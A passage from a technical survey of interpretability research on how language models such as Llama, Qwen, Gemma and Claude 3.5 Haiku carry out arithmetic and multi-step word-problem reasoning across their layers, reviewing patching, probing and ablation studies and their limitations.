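The logit lens is also misleading about when the information arrives. The plus sign became readable at the last position in layer 37. But when Baeumel and colleagues replaced the attention output at that position in layer 14 alone with the output from a matching subtraction, the probability of the correct sum fell by more than 30%. The model evidently has information about the operator more than 20 layers before the logit lens shows it. In 64% of prompts, only one operand ever became the top prediction. Baeumel and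 colleagues take this as a sign that the model treats addition as a function that transforms one number by the other, but the logit lens may have missed the other number.

### Many partial answers at once

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that late MLPs produce the result through many simple rules applied by individual neurons, rather than by adding one column at a time and carrying, as taught in school. The answer is the number with the most combined support from these rules.

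An MLP's output is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by the activation of one neuron, so researchers can patch neurons one at a time. In Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers, probes could read the answer at the last position from about layer 16 onward. In those layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to preserve most of the model's arithmetic performance.

On the prompt "226 − 68 =", one neuron in layer 24 responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to an even operand, a result with a certain remainder, or a pattern of digits. These rules can identify 158 together, even if none does so alone. If one neuron raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180 and another raises the scores of numbers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 get both increases, and further rules can be enough to separate 158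 from the other two. Nikankin and colleagues call this combination of rules a bag of heuristics.

They matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such rule, then disabled all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on prompts where the rule applied, and by less on other prompts. Disabling neurons from several rules relevant to a prompt reduced accuracy much more, as expected if each rule contributes only part of the answer. Prompts the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, but these neurons raised the correct answer's score slightly less.

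The rules are the researchers' own categories. A neuron counts as a match if its strongest responses overlap with a rule's predictions by more than 60%, so it may also do other things. Nikankin and colleagues note that their models read numbers such as 226 as single tokens. A model that reads one digit at a time might calculate in a more familiar way.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) also found separate calculations running in parallel in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic. They replaced the model's MLPs with an approximation made of features, units that are easier to interpret than neurons. They traced how the features influence one another, then tested the resulting explanations by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

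To add 36 and 59, the model uses one pathway for the approximate size and another for the last digit. The first combines "near 36" with "near 60" to give a sum near 92. The second combines a 6 with a 9 to give a last digit of 5. Together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

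The feature that combines a final 6 with a final 9 also works in texts without a plus sign. For example, the model uses it to predict 1995 as the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose first volume appeared around 1960. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for a final 9 and a final 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step. In (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push the model toward answering "9", but they also activate features that use the 9 in the multiplication.

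These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain how the model picks the two numbers to add.

A model can follow an algorithm even when it computes through parallel pathways. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes an addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that represents numbers as positions on several circles. On a circle that repeats every ten numbers, for example, 6 + 8 ends up at 4. The module finds the sum's position on every circle in parallel, and the positions together identify the sum. This method is orderly, though people don't add this way. One analysis could treat a neuron that responds to sums ending in 4 as a separate heuristic, while another treats it as part of a circle. Multiplication may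 be less orderly. Deng et al. conclude in *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* that models learn it as a series of increasingly complex shortcuts.

In both the heuristics and circle accounts, much of the computation happens in parallel. This could help explain why skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B had so little effect on the contributions of later layers on GSM8K. If many neurons each add a little evidence for the right number, they can be in different layers without depending on one another.

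### The same sum as symbols, code and a story

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether the heuristics a model uses for "226 − 68 =" also work when the same subtraction appears in a word problem. They gave three Llama-3 models each calculation as symbols, as Python code and as a one-step word problem. In Llama-3-8B, probes could read the answer at least half the time from layer 19 onward in all three formats. In each of the two smaller models, the layer where probes first reached this accuracy was also the same for every format.

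The formats also shared many of their most important neurons. Disabling these shared neurons quickly destroyed the model's ability to calculate in every format, while disabling the same number of random neurons had little effect. Replacing the activations of all the other late neurons with their averages left performance mostly intact, as long as the attention components and the earlier layers still worked normally.

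Some calculations succeeded in one format and failed in another. For example, Llama-3-8B solved 97% of the multiplications written as code but only 75% of those written as symbols. Copying the activations of the shared neurons from a successful run into the failed one corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85% in multiplication. Naganna and colleagues conclude that most failures occur because the model activates the shared neurons incorrectly, not because it uses different neurons.

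The patch could also have supplied the finished answer, because the successful run used the same two numbers and its late neurons already favored the correct result. Most of the rules found in the shared neurons also describe the result rather than the operands. The experiment therefore shows that a failed run can use these activations, but it does not show what went wrong before them.

### Getting from a story to an operation

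A word problem requires the model to choose an operation as well as carry it out. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, studied the two skills separately. In one problem, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. The abstract step is finding the expression 12 × (50/60), and the computation step is evaluating it to get 10.

Without a chain of thought, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models were much better at writing such expressions than at calculating their values. In the four larger models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, a chain of thought raised accuracy by an average of 59 percentage points on the calculation, 18 on writing the expression with numbers, and 7 on writing it with letters instead. This suggests that many wrong answers come from poor arithmetic rather than from misunderstanding the problem. But the comparison favors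 writing expressions, because writing one takes several passes through the model.

Cheng and colleagues used simple stories with one or two operations to test whether the same order holds within a single pass. Two stories might both contain 5 and 3, but someone buys 3 apples in one and eats 3 in the other. In Llama-3 8B, the logit lens and patching suggested that the operation reaches the last position in layers 13 and 14, and the operands in layers 15 and 16. The MLPs begin to compute the result in layer 18.

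In a further experiment, the researchers copied the last position's hidden state from a problem that requires 5 + 3 into one that requires 11 − 7. If layers 13 and 14 hold only the operation, the patched model should add the second problem's numbers and get 18. The probability of 18 rose from layer 13, peaked at layer 14 and fell when the patched state began to include the 5 and the 3. From layer 18, the patch reliably produced 8, the answer to the first problem.

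The shift toward 18 is good evidence that the later layers combined the operation from one problem with the numbers from the other. Neither original problem has 18 as its answer, so the patch can't have supplied a finished result. The patch also worked when the first problem contained letters. Copying the state from a problem with the answer x − y into one that requires 5 + 3 shifted the prediction toward 2. The stories didn't need similar wording, and multiplication and division also transferred.

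The operation thus behaves like an abstract relation, but in a one-step problem it is just a choice among four operators. According to Cheng and colleagues, attention moves an already inferred operator to the last position, so the model may make that choice before layer 13, perhaps at the word "buys" or "eats".

The layer numbers agree well with the deletion experiments, in which layers 15 and 18 were critical for mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B.

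### Four stages in a problem about duck eggs

*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) extends the two-stage account to longer problems and a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. It illustrates this with a GSM8K problem in which Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. Janet eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, and the question is how much she makes per day.

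| Stage | Ends at layer | What the model should have by then |
|---|---|---|
| Schema abstraction | 22 | Some amount is produced, two parts of it are used, and the rest is sold |
| Operation planning | 36 | (x − y − z) × u |
| Operand binding | 40 | (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 |
| Computation | 80 | 18 |

The formulas in the right column are an interpretation, and nobody has read them from the hidden states. To find the boundaries between stages, Qu and Gomes used problem templates that each keep one story but change the names and numbers. They looked at the position just before the answer when the model had to answer directly. Llama solved 24% of the problems this way, compared with 95% when it wrote out its reasoning. The similarity measurements and probes that define the four stages cover only the 1,200 problems it solved directly.

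First, they measured the cosine similarity between hidden states from the same template and from different templates, and looked for sudden drops from one layer to the next. At layers 22 and 36, states from different templates became less similar, while states from the same template stayed about as similar. At layer 40, states from the same template also became less similar, as expected if information about the particular numbers had just entered the hidden states. Both similarities fell again at the last layer.

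Similarity shows when the hidden states change but not what changes, so Qu and Gomes trained probes on some templates and tested them on others. At layer 22, accuracy for names and objects from the story fell from 78% to 53%, close to chance, while the operators were clearly readable. The numbers became readable at layer 40, with 77% accuracy. Accuracy for the final answer rose from chance at layer 40 to 93% at layer 80.

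The probes found no comparable change at layer 36. Qu and Gomes had no label for a complete plan, because many equivalent formulas can solve the same problem. The drop in similarity shows a change at layer 36, but only patching identifies it as planning.

### Patching the plan and the numbers

For the planning experiments, Qu and Gomes paired each problem with a version that has an extra clause and requires one more operation. They padded the shorter problem so that both had the same number of tokens. In each run, they replaced the longer problem's hidden states at one layer with those of the shorter problem, then let the model write out a solution.

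The patching effect is 1 if the patch makes the longer problem's correct answer as unlikely as it would be for the shorter problem, and 0 if the patch changes nothing. It was 1.00 before layer 22 and 0.21 at layer 36. After layer 36, replacing the question's activations has little influence, because the later tokens already contain most of the information they use from the question.

In a second experiment, both problems came with the same written solution, which was complete for the shorter problem but lacked a step for the longer one. The researchers patched only the last token of this solution and measured whether the model was ready to give its final answer. The effect rose from 0.08 at layer 30 to 0.88 at layer 36, so by then the hidden state at that token determined whether the model treated the solution as finished. Patching the attention outputs alone had its largest effect in the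 same range.

To locate operand binding, they patched between two versions of the same template with the same operations but different numbers. The effect of replacing the question fell from 0.62 at layer 39 to 0.26 at layer 40. When they patched only the position before the answer, the effect rose from 0.12 to 0.48 between those layers, and attention accounted for much of the increase. Information about the extra operation therefore reaches later tokens mostly before the numbers do. The two stages overlap, though, because replacing the numbers in the question had already lost more than a third of its effect by layer 39.

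It is less certain that the information at layer 36 is a plan. The padding contains no digits, but a clause that requires another calculation usually adds a number. The model might therefore treat the written solution as unfinished because a number is unused, without representing the whole formula. Pairs with the same numbers but different operations, like the stories about buying and eating, would be a stricter test.

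The evidence for schema abstraction has a similar gap. Names become unreadable at the last position, which shows that a detail has disappeared there but not that an abstract structure has replaced it. The readable operators are better evidence, but they don't show how the quantities are related. Qu and Gomes also don't compare templates with different stories but the same formula, which would test for structure more directly.

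### A clause that should not matter

Language models often make mistakes when a problem contains irrelevant information. The duck problem, for example, might mention that five of the eggs are smaller than usual. When Llama-3.3-70B wrote out its reasoning, such clauses reduced its accuracy from 95% to 78%. Neutral clauses with the same numbers reduced it only to 90%, so the extra digits alone don't explain the whole drop.

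To find out where these mistakes arise, Qu and Gomes took problems that the model solved with a neutral clause but failed with an irrelevant clause that seemed to matter. They copied the question's hidden states from the successful run into the failed one. Copying them below layer 22 restored the correct answer's probability almost completely, but the effect fell to 0.10 by layer 36. They conclude that the irrelevant clause corrupts the operation plan. The timing fits this conclusion, but the conclusion relies on the same interpretation of layers 22 to 36 as the earlier experiments.

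They then looked for attention heads that respond to the irrelevant clause. They found the first sentence in each wrong solution that used the clause's number, and measured how each head affected the score of that sentence's first token:

head score = sum over the clause's tokens of (attention to the token × effect of the copied content on the score)

A head's score is positive if its attention to the clause pushes the model toward starting the mistaken sentence, and negative if it pushes the model away from starting it. In layers 23 to 36, Qu and Gomes found 163 heads with clearly positive scores and 134 with clearly negative ones. They call these 297 heads a compact set. The set is about 6% of all the model's heads, but a third of the 896 heads in those 14 layers.

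### What the 297 heads do

Disabling all 297 heads reduced accuracy from 100% to 2% on 4,752 ordinary problems that the model had solved. Disabling only the positive heads reduced it to 6%, and disabling only the negative ones reduced it to 47%. With 297 random heads disabled instead, the model still solved 98% of the problems.

The random heads came from outside layers 23 to 36, so another 297 heads from within that range might matter just as much. Disabling a third of the heads in 14 consecutive layers elsewhere would show whether this range matters more than others.

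In the opposite experiment, the researchers doubled the output of the heads on problems that the model had failed because of an irrelevant clause.

| Heads with doubled output | Failed problems then solved |
|---|---|
| 134 negative heads | 51% |
| 163 positive heads | 33% |
| All 297 heads | 45% |
| 135 random heads from other layers | 19% |

The random heads recovered 19%, probably because almost any disturbance can correct some problems that a model only just gets wrong. Subtracting this from the negative heads' 51% leaves 32 percentage points, the fairest measure of their effect. Doubling the positive heads also helped, although they seemed to promote the mistake. Qu and Gomes explain that the score measures only a head's direct effect on one token, whereas doubling a head changes everything it does throughout the solution. The score is therefore a poor guide to a head's overall role.

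The advantage was much smaller in the other two models. In Gemma-2-9B, doubling the negative heads recovered 31% of the failures and doubling the positive heads recovered 37%, compared with 22% for random heads. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the corresponding figures were 26%, 24% and 21%, which are not clearly different given the uncertainty. Disabling the heads did great damage in both models, but the negative heads mattered more in Qwen, while the positive heads mattered more in Llama and Gemma.

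To check whether the heads are responsible specifically for planning, two people independently labeled 60 wrong solutions from each condition without knowing which heads the researchers had disabled. They counted an error as a planning failure if the model had understood the problem but used the wrong operations or left some out. With the 297 heads disabled, 91% of the errors were planning failures according to both people, compared with 10% when random heads were disabled.

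In one problem, fog takes 398 minutes to cover every 3 miles of a city that is 42 miles across, so it takes 5,572 minutes to cover the whole city. With random heads disabled, the model chose the right operations and answered 5,570. With the 297 heads disabled, it worked out the time per mile but then answered 398.

The labels are the best evidence that the heads contribute to planning, because they show what kind of errors occurred as well as how many. But they still depend on the same unmatched control. Disabling the random heads caused few errors, which probably came from problems where the model was already likely to slip. A model that has lost a third of its heads in 14 layers might skip steps just because the damage is severe. If disabling heads from layers 40 to 53 did as much damage but caused mostly arithmetic errors, that would be much stronger evidence for a planning stage.

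### The same order at different depths

In Llama-3.3-70B, the probes gave similar results on SVAMP, another set of elementary word problems. Story details became unreadable at layer 22, numbers became readable at layer 40, and the answer emerged in later layers. On questions about family relations in invented biographies, relation words were readable by layer 22. The names needed for the intermediate steps became somewhat readable at layer 39, though accuracy never exceeded 66%. Qu and Gomes call this a proof of concept and note that binding and computation are harder to separate in this task.

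The order of the boundaries was the same in Gemma and Qwen, but their depths were not.

| End of stage | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema abstraction | Layer 22 of 80 (0.28) | Layer 11 of 42 (0.26) | Layer 23 of 48 (0.48) |
| Operation planning | Layer 36 (0.45) | Layer 27 (0.64) | Layer 31 (0.65) |
| Operand binding | Layer 40 (0.50) | Layer 32 (0.76) | Layer 37 (0.77) |

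Qwen finishes schema abstraction at a relative depth of 0.48, by which point Llama has already finished planning. Gemma matches Llama at the first boundary and Qwen at the other two. The computation stage takes up half of Llama's layers but only about a quarter of the layers in the other models. Planning happens just before the middle of the network in Llama, but not in Gemma or Qwen.

Nepal and colleagues also found that the layers critical for mathematics came later in Qwen than in Llama, so the late numbers in Qwen are probably not an artifact of the method. In the word problems of Cheng and colleagues, the operands reached the last position of Llama-3 8B at a relative depth of about 0.5, the same as in Llama-3.3-70B. Relative depth seems to work fairly well for comparing models within the Llama family, but not for comparing Llama with Qwen.

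## Layers during written chain-of-thought reasoning

The four stages that Qu and Gomes propose describe a model that has to answer immediately. When a model writes out its steps, it runs through all its layers again for every token, and most tokens need little reasoning. To write "16 − 3 = 13", it copies the 16 and the 3 from the problem and calculates only the 13. The stages might repeat in the same order at every token, or the layers might do different work depending on the token's purpose.

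### Copying and inferring with the same heads

Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *How to think step-by-step*, gave the first detailed account of what happens inside a model as it writes a chain of thought. They tested Llama-2 7B, which has 32 layers, on logic problems about invented categories, so the model had to rely on the text rather than on what it had learned in training about real things. One problem states that tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, then asks whether Max is bright. After a few worked examples, the model restates the facts about Max and lempuses, infers that Max is a tumpus, adds that tumpuses are bright, and concludes that Max is bright.

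Dutta and colleagues divided this solution into ten subtasks. The model chooses what to write about next in five of them, copies a statement from the problem in three, and infers a new statement, such as "Max is a tumpus", in two. They looked for the attention heads that matter for each kind of subtask and replaced the output of all the others with an average. The sets of heads overlapped heavily, and those selected for inference could handle all ten subtasks, which suggests that copying and inferring are not separate operations. The model kept over 90% of its accuracy with about 400 of its 1,024 heads. Losing heads hurt the model most when it chose the first statement and when it drew the first inference.

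They then used three measurements to see what happens at each depth. The first used probes to predict, from the hidden states of two category words, whether the problem states a relation between them, denies it or doesn't mention it. Accuracy was already well above chance after the first layer, peaked between layers 10 and 15, and then declined. Linear probes failed, so the researchers used small neural networks, which can compute more on their own.

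The second measurement applied the model's output layer to each head's output. In the first half of the model, the heads mostly favored tokens that reflect general associations from pretraining. After about layer 16, more heads favored a token that follows the current one somewhere in the prompt. The third measurement identified heads that write the correct next token directly. In every subtask, several heads did this at once, all in layer 16 or later.

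Dutta and colleagues describe the shift from general associations to information from the prompt as a functional rift near the middle of the model. However, the shift looked much the same in all ten subtasks, so it seems to be a property of the model rather than of reasoning. Two of the three measurements also depend on the output layer, which decodes late layers better than early ones. An early head could carry information from the prompt in a form the output layer can't decode, as happened with the plus sign in GPT-NeoX-20B.

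The heads that write the answer receive it through several pathways. When the next word is "tumpus", some pathways start in the problem and others in the steps the model has already written. Both inferences use pathways from the written steps, but copying a statement does not. A few pathways start in the worked examples, where the same word plays a different role, but these become rarer as the solution progresses. The researchers traced the pathways by following attention, without changing the text at the source, so the results don't show how much each pathway contributes.

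*Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2023) had earlier looked for ordered steps within a single pass. It used attention patterns to predict which statements in a problem LLaMA 7B would need and how it had to combine them. The useful statements could be identified by layer 2, but how they fit together became clear only in the middle layers. The model answered with a single token, the logic problems needed at most one inference, and the researchers had first removed 13 to 15 of the model's 32 layers, which it could do without. A model that writes its steps can find a statement in one pass and combine it with another in a later pass, so it may not need to find statements in early layers and combine them in later ones within any single pass.

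### When each intermediate result appears

*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models work out an answer while reading the problem or while writing the steps. A typical problem gives A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3 and asks for A. From three examples, the model learns to copy both equations, write "B = 5", copy the equation for A again, substitute 5 for B to get "A = 1 + 5", and finish with "A = 6".

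They trained a separate linear probe for every variable, token position and layer, with no sum appearing in both the training and test data. Before the written steps, the best probes for Qwen2.5-7B found B in 50.5% of problems and A in 17.9%. During the written steps, the best probes found B in 100% and A in over 97%. Accuracy first exceeded 90% for B in the equation "B = 5" and for A in the equation "A = 6". Accuracy began to rise only a few tokens before the model wrote the value.

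Eight other models with 3 to 34 billion parameters gave similar results. In five of the nine models, the score for A before the written steps was exactly 17.8%, which suggests that the probes had only learned to guess a common digit. The score for B at that point ranged from 29% to 67%, so many of the models had probably done some of the work on the single addition in advance, but they had not combined it with the second one.

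In a harder version, the problem included a third equation that the answer doesn't depend on. Before the written steps, the probes read its value about as well as B's (44% compared with 48%). During the written steps, the score for B rose to 100%, while the best score for the irrelevant value was only 24%. Kudo and colleagues suggest that the model avoids calculating what it doesn't need. However, the worked examples all had the same layout, so the model could have learned from position which equation to ignore.

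These scores come from the best layer at each token, so they show where in the text a value appears but not in which layer. They still make it plausible that the model repeats the sequence found in one-step problems for each equation, with attention gathering the numbers and later MLPs adding them. If each value forms just before the model writes it, no forward pass has to do more than one addition. In the two-step tasks of Yang and colleagues, by contrast, the subtasks follow one another through the layers at a single token.

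Kudo and colleagues tested which parts of the text the model uses by running it on two problems with different numbers. They copied hidden states from one run into the other, one equation and four layers at a time, while keeping the written text fixed. Changing the hidden states of the written steps often changed the final answer, but changing those of the problem had little effect. Qwen2.5-7B relied mainly on the most recent place where the needed information appeared. To write the 5 in "B = 5", it used the written equation "B = 2 + 3" and hardly used the same equation in the problem. To write the 5 in "A = 1 + 5", it used "B = 5". Models outside the Qwen family also showed a weak dependence on the problem.

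This seems to conflict with the pathways that Dutta and colleagues traced from the problem to the answer, possibly because the tasks differ. The logic problems already contain the required word, such as "tumpus", whereas the values 5 and 6 in the arithmetic problems appear only once the model has written them.

### The kind of step and its place in a proof

The arithmetic solutions have a fixed format, which real solutions lack. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, studied freely written solutions to mathematical problems by Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-31B. They divided each solution into passages and sorted these into eight operations, based on the mathematician George Pólya's account of problem solving:

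- extracting information from the problem
- translating it into symbols
- breaking the problem into parts
- recalling a formula
- deducing a conclusion
- rearranging an expression
- doing arithmetic
- stating the final answer

GPT-5 assigned the labels, and it agreed with the majority of human annotators on 64 of 84 sample passages.

The researchers tested how well the hidden state at the middle token of each passage revealed the operation. The operations were easiest to tell apart in the middle layers of all three models. Individual words explain some of the separation, since "therefore" often introduces a conclusion. For Qwen3-8B, a classifier that used only which words a passage contained had an AUROC of 0.849 (guessing gives 0.5), while probes on hidden states averaged over the passage reached 0.937. A classifier that used only the passage's position in the solution scored 0.718.

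In early layers, the evidence for an operation was concentrated in a few tokens. Toward the middle layers, it spread more evenly across the passage. Hidden states for the same word in different operations, such as a deduction and a calculation, were mixed together in early layers. They separated in the middle and later layers, then became more mixed again in the last layer. The middle layers therefore represent the operation a word is part of as well as the word itself.

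Jeong and colleagues tested where this information comes from by running the models again on the same text while blocking attention from the first token of a passage to the 30 tokens before it. The hidden state at the first token then showed less sign of the passage's operation. The preceding text therefore helps make a new step partly recognizable at its first token. The experiment doesn't show that the model uses this information to decide what to write next, because the text was fixed and the researchers measured only the hidden state.

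A more basic limitation is that GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading the text, so any hidden state that summarizes the text well enough would reveal them. Deductions may be easiest to recognize in the middle layers because those layers best represent the meaning of text, whether or not the model performs the deductions there. Results from solutions with wrong final answers fit this interpretation, since the operation was almost as easy to recognize in passages with factual errors (0.955) as in passages without them (0.971).

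Zhong, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *From Chains to DAGs*, looked for a statement's position in a proof, which is less visible in the wording. Suppose Fiona is cold, cold people are green, and green people are young. Then "Fiona is cold" is at depth 0, "Fiona is green" at depth 1 and "Fiona is young" at depth 2. Because a conclusion can depend on several others, a proof can form a graph rather than a simple chain. For each statement, they gave the model all the facts and rules followed by the statement, averaged the hidden states over the statement's tokens, and trained linear probes to rank statements by depth.

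The probes worked best across a broad range of intermediate layers in Qwen3-14B. They did much worse when the input included the statement but not the facts and rules, so the statement's wording alone doesn't reveal its depth. The probes did better on larger models, while extra training for reasoning made little difference. They also tended to be more accurate on problems that the model answered correctly, though the scores for correctly and incorrectly answered problems overlapped considerably.

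The depth probe placed statements early in the proof most accurately from earlier layers, and statements deeper in the proof most accurately from later layers. The model may be working through the proof layer by layer, but a shift in the probe's estimates could also produce this pattern. Zhong and colleagues trained the probe to put statements in the right order, which doesn't fix the numbers it assigns. If all its estimates rose in later layers, they would appear more accurate for deep statements and less accurate for shallow ones. The statements also came from the dataset's proofs, so the experiment shows how a model represents steps it is given, not how it produces its own.

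### What averaging over tokens hides

Many layer profiles of written reasoning average over all the tokens in a solution, including punctuation, copied numbers and words like "the". Suppose the model calculates at only five of a solution's 100 tokens, and removing layer 20 causes 100% damage at those five and none elsewhere. Layer 20's average score is then 5%. A layer whose removal causes 10% damage at every token scores 10%, even though the calculation depends far more on layer 20.

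An average across tokens can fall at a layer that isn't typical of any type of word. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) measured when the correct next token first becomes the top prediction under the logit lens. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, this happens at around layer 5 for function words such as "the", but closer to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. In a text with equal numbers of both types, the average would be layer 12 or 13.

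Models trained to reason show a similar contrast in long solutions. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, compared the prediction at each layer with the final one and recorded the first layer where the two were close. In an example from GPT-OSS-120B, words such as "and" and "is" settled in shallow layers. Tokens after an operator or an equals sign settled much later, as did the answer, "13". When "13" appeared again, its prediction settled earlier than the first time, presumably because the model could now copy it instead of calculating it.

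They also calculated the share of tokens in each solution that settled only in roughly the last 15% of layers. They divided the solutions into five groups by this share and compared the groups' average accuracy. The share correlated positively with accuracy in 30 of 32 combinations of model and test, with an average correlation of 0.69. A correlation based on five points can easily be high by chance, but the consistency suggests that late-settling tokens are worth studying separately.

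In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026), Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas compared the effects of layer and token type. They had two models write out solutions to GSM8K problems, then asked them for the answers to the same problems without any steps. They copied the hidden state of one token from the written solution into the end of the second prompt, at the same layer, and let the model continue. The table shows how often this led to the correct answer.

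| Source of the copied hidden state | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 19.6% | 24.9% |
| Middle layers | 31.4% | 27.9% |
| Late layers | 30.0% | 33.8% |
| Verbs | 41.8% | 47.4% |
| People and things in the story | 36.1% | 39.6% |
| Punctuation | 16.1% | 22.0% |
| Numbers that enter a calculation | 13.2% | 11.5% |

The success rate varied much more with token type than with layer. In Llama, it differed by 29 percentage points between verbs and the numbers in calculations, and by 12 points between groups of layers.

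Surprisingly, patches from verbs work better than patches from numbers. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that the states of words carry more information for solving the problem. But patches from verbs also tended to make the model write out its reasoning, while patches from mathematical tokens tended to produce a short answer. Both models solve over 80% of these problems when they write out their steps, so a patch could succeed just by getting the model to do that. Copying a verb's state from the solution to a different problem would show how much of the effect comes from this.

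In *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) trained three models to answer questions about short sets of facts and rules. They then set to zero the hidden states of either the periods and question mark or all the other tokens. In five of the 12 layers of GPT-2, the punctuation was both necessary and sufficient for the correct answer, so the model had apparently collected the content of the sentences at those tokens. The same was true of only one of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model and of none in Gemma. Punctuation may thus account for some of the reasoning in one model's layer profile and almost none in another's, so it can't simply be left out as noise.

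The type of token that reasoning features respond to can also change with depth. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) reports that the features associated with reasoning in a Qwen3 model respond mostly to content words at layer 20 and to words that organize the argument at layer 30. Average activity over all tokens could be similar at both layers, which would hide this change.

Averaging over heads also hides differences between them. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) describes three heads in the last layer of Qwen3-8B. One attends mostly to the current token, one carries a newly derived fact to later steps, and one copies whole phrases. The paper shows these patterns only for the last layer, so it isn't clear whether such heads are more common at some depths than others.

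The problem affects the head statistics of Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues because they use the activity at every generated token. Part of the middle-layer peak in these statistics could come from ordinary wording. A better comparison would measure each layer separately at tokens with the same function, for instance only at the position just before the result of a calculation.

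### Influence between steps in long solutions

Long solutions raise a further question, which is whether the model continues to use its earlier steps. Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, studied this in models trained to write at length before they answer, including GPT-OSS-20B, QwQ-32B-Preview and distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. They measured the influence of an earlier token on a later one by

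influence = average over heads of |attention weight × effect of that weight on the prediction error|

where the effect is the change in error per unit of attention. They averaged this over all the tokens in a pair of steps, which gives a map of how strongly each step depends on the others at each layer.

Correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems differed in two ways. In incorrect solutions, the early layers drew mostly on the current step and its neighbors, and little on the problem or the first steps. In the late layers, the influence of the reasoning faded with depth in all solutions, but it faded faster in incorrect ones, where the final summary depended mostly on itself and the last few steps.

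To test whether these patterns cause errors, Xu and colleagues modified the models' computation during text generation. In the first quarter of the layers, they guaranteed a minimum share of attention to the problem and earlier steps. In the last quarter, they added a scaled-down average of the previous step's hidden states to the hidden state at the start of the next step. On the 2025 AIME competition problems, the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 rose from 54.9% to 66.7%. Most other gains were smaller. For example, the same model improved from 72.6% to 74.5% on the 2024 problems. For GPT-OSS-20B, each change alone added 2 to 2.5 percentage points on the 2025 problems, and both together added about 7.

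The changes mostly fixed cases where the model had lost track of a premise or an earlier result, and rarely fixed conceptual mistakes. This fits the diagnosis, but Xu and colleagues call the causal link suggestive but unproven. Wrong solutions may be more repetitive or confused, which could itself concentrate influence on nearby text. Widening the affected ranges from a quarter to a half of the layers reduced the gains, so the changes work best near the two ends. Applying them only to the middle layers would test more directly whether the location matters.

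If the diagnosis is right, the early and late layers do more during long reasoning than the usual account suggests. The early layers would retrieve information from distant steps as well as process words, and the late layers would keep the answer connected to the reasoning as well as prepare the next token.

### What the written steps leave out

Kudo and colleagues call the written steps faithful in the fairly narrow sense that the final answer depends on them. They kept the text fixed during patching, so they didn't test whether the problem had already determined what the model would write, and they explicitly leave that question open. They contrast their approach with tests that put a hint in the prompt and check whether the written reasoning mentions it. A model could pass one test and fail the other, because an answer can depend on every written step even if the steps omit the reason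 the model chose them.

Written steps also show little about the computation within each one. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, doesn't add 36 and 59 the way it describes. If it writes "36 + 59 = 95" in a longer solution, the later steps may well depend on the 95, but the text doesn't show how the layers computed it.

The hidden states and the written text can also differ when the solution is wrong. Mehrafarin and colleagues found that at least one patch produced the correct answer in over 99% of problems, including nearly all of those with a wrong written solution. This rate is high partly because a 150-token solution in a 32-layer model allows about 2,400 patches, and only one has to work. When the researchers replaced the hidden states of successful patches with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% still led to the correct answer. Successful patches were also much rarer when the written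 solution was wrong. The hidden states of a wrong solution evidently contain something useful in places, but not necessarily a finished answer that is missing from the text.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that adding the same meaningless sequence of tokens to every question can improve a model's performance. These filler tokens can't contain information about the problem, but they give the model more positions at which to compute. The size of the gain depends on which tokens are used, and the best choice varies between models. The study doesn't attribute the gain to extra computation alone, because added tokens also change the positions and attention patterns of the rest of the text. Even so, the words at a position don't reliably show what the layers compute there.

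Few of these experiments involve long solutions from models trained to reason. Dutta and colleagues used an older model and ten fixed subtasks, Kudo and colleagues used solutions of about six short equations, and Zhong and colleagues supplied the statements themselves. Xu and colleagues and Chen, Peng and colleagues studied long solutions, but they measured influence and the timing of predictions without identifying the intermediate results. Jeong and colleagues identified the kind of step but left out checking and backtracking, which can extend over many steps. A model that abandons a wrong approach has to stop using results that are still in its text, and none of these studies traced which layers do that.
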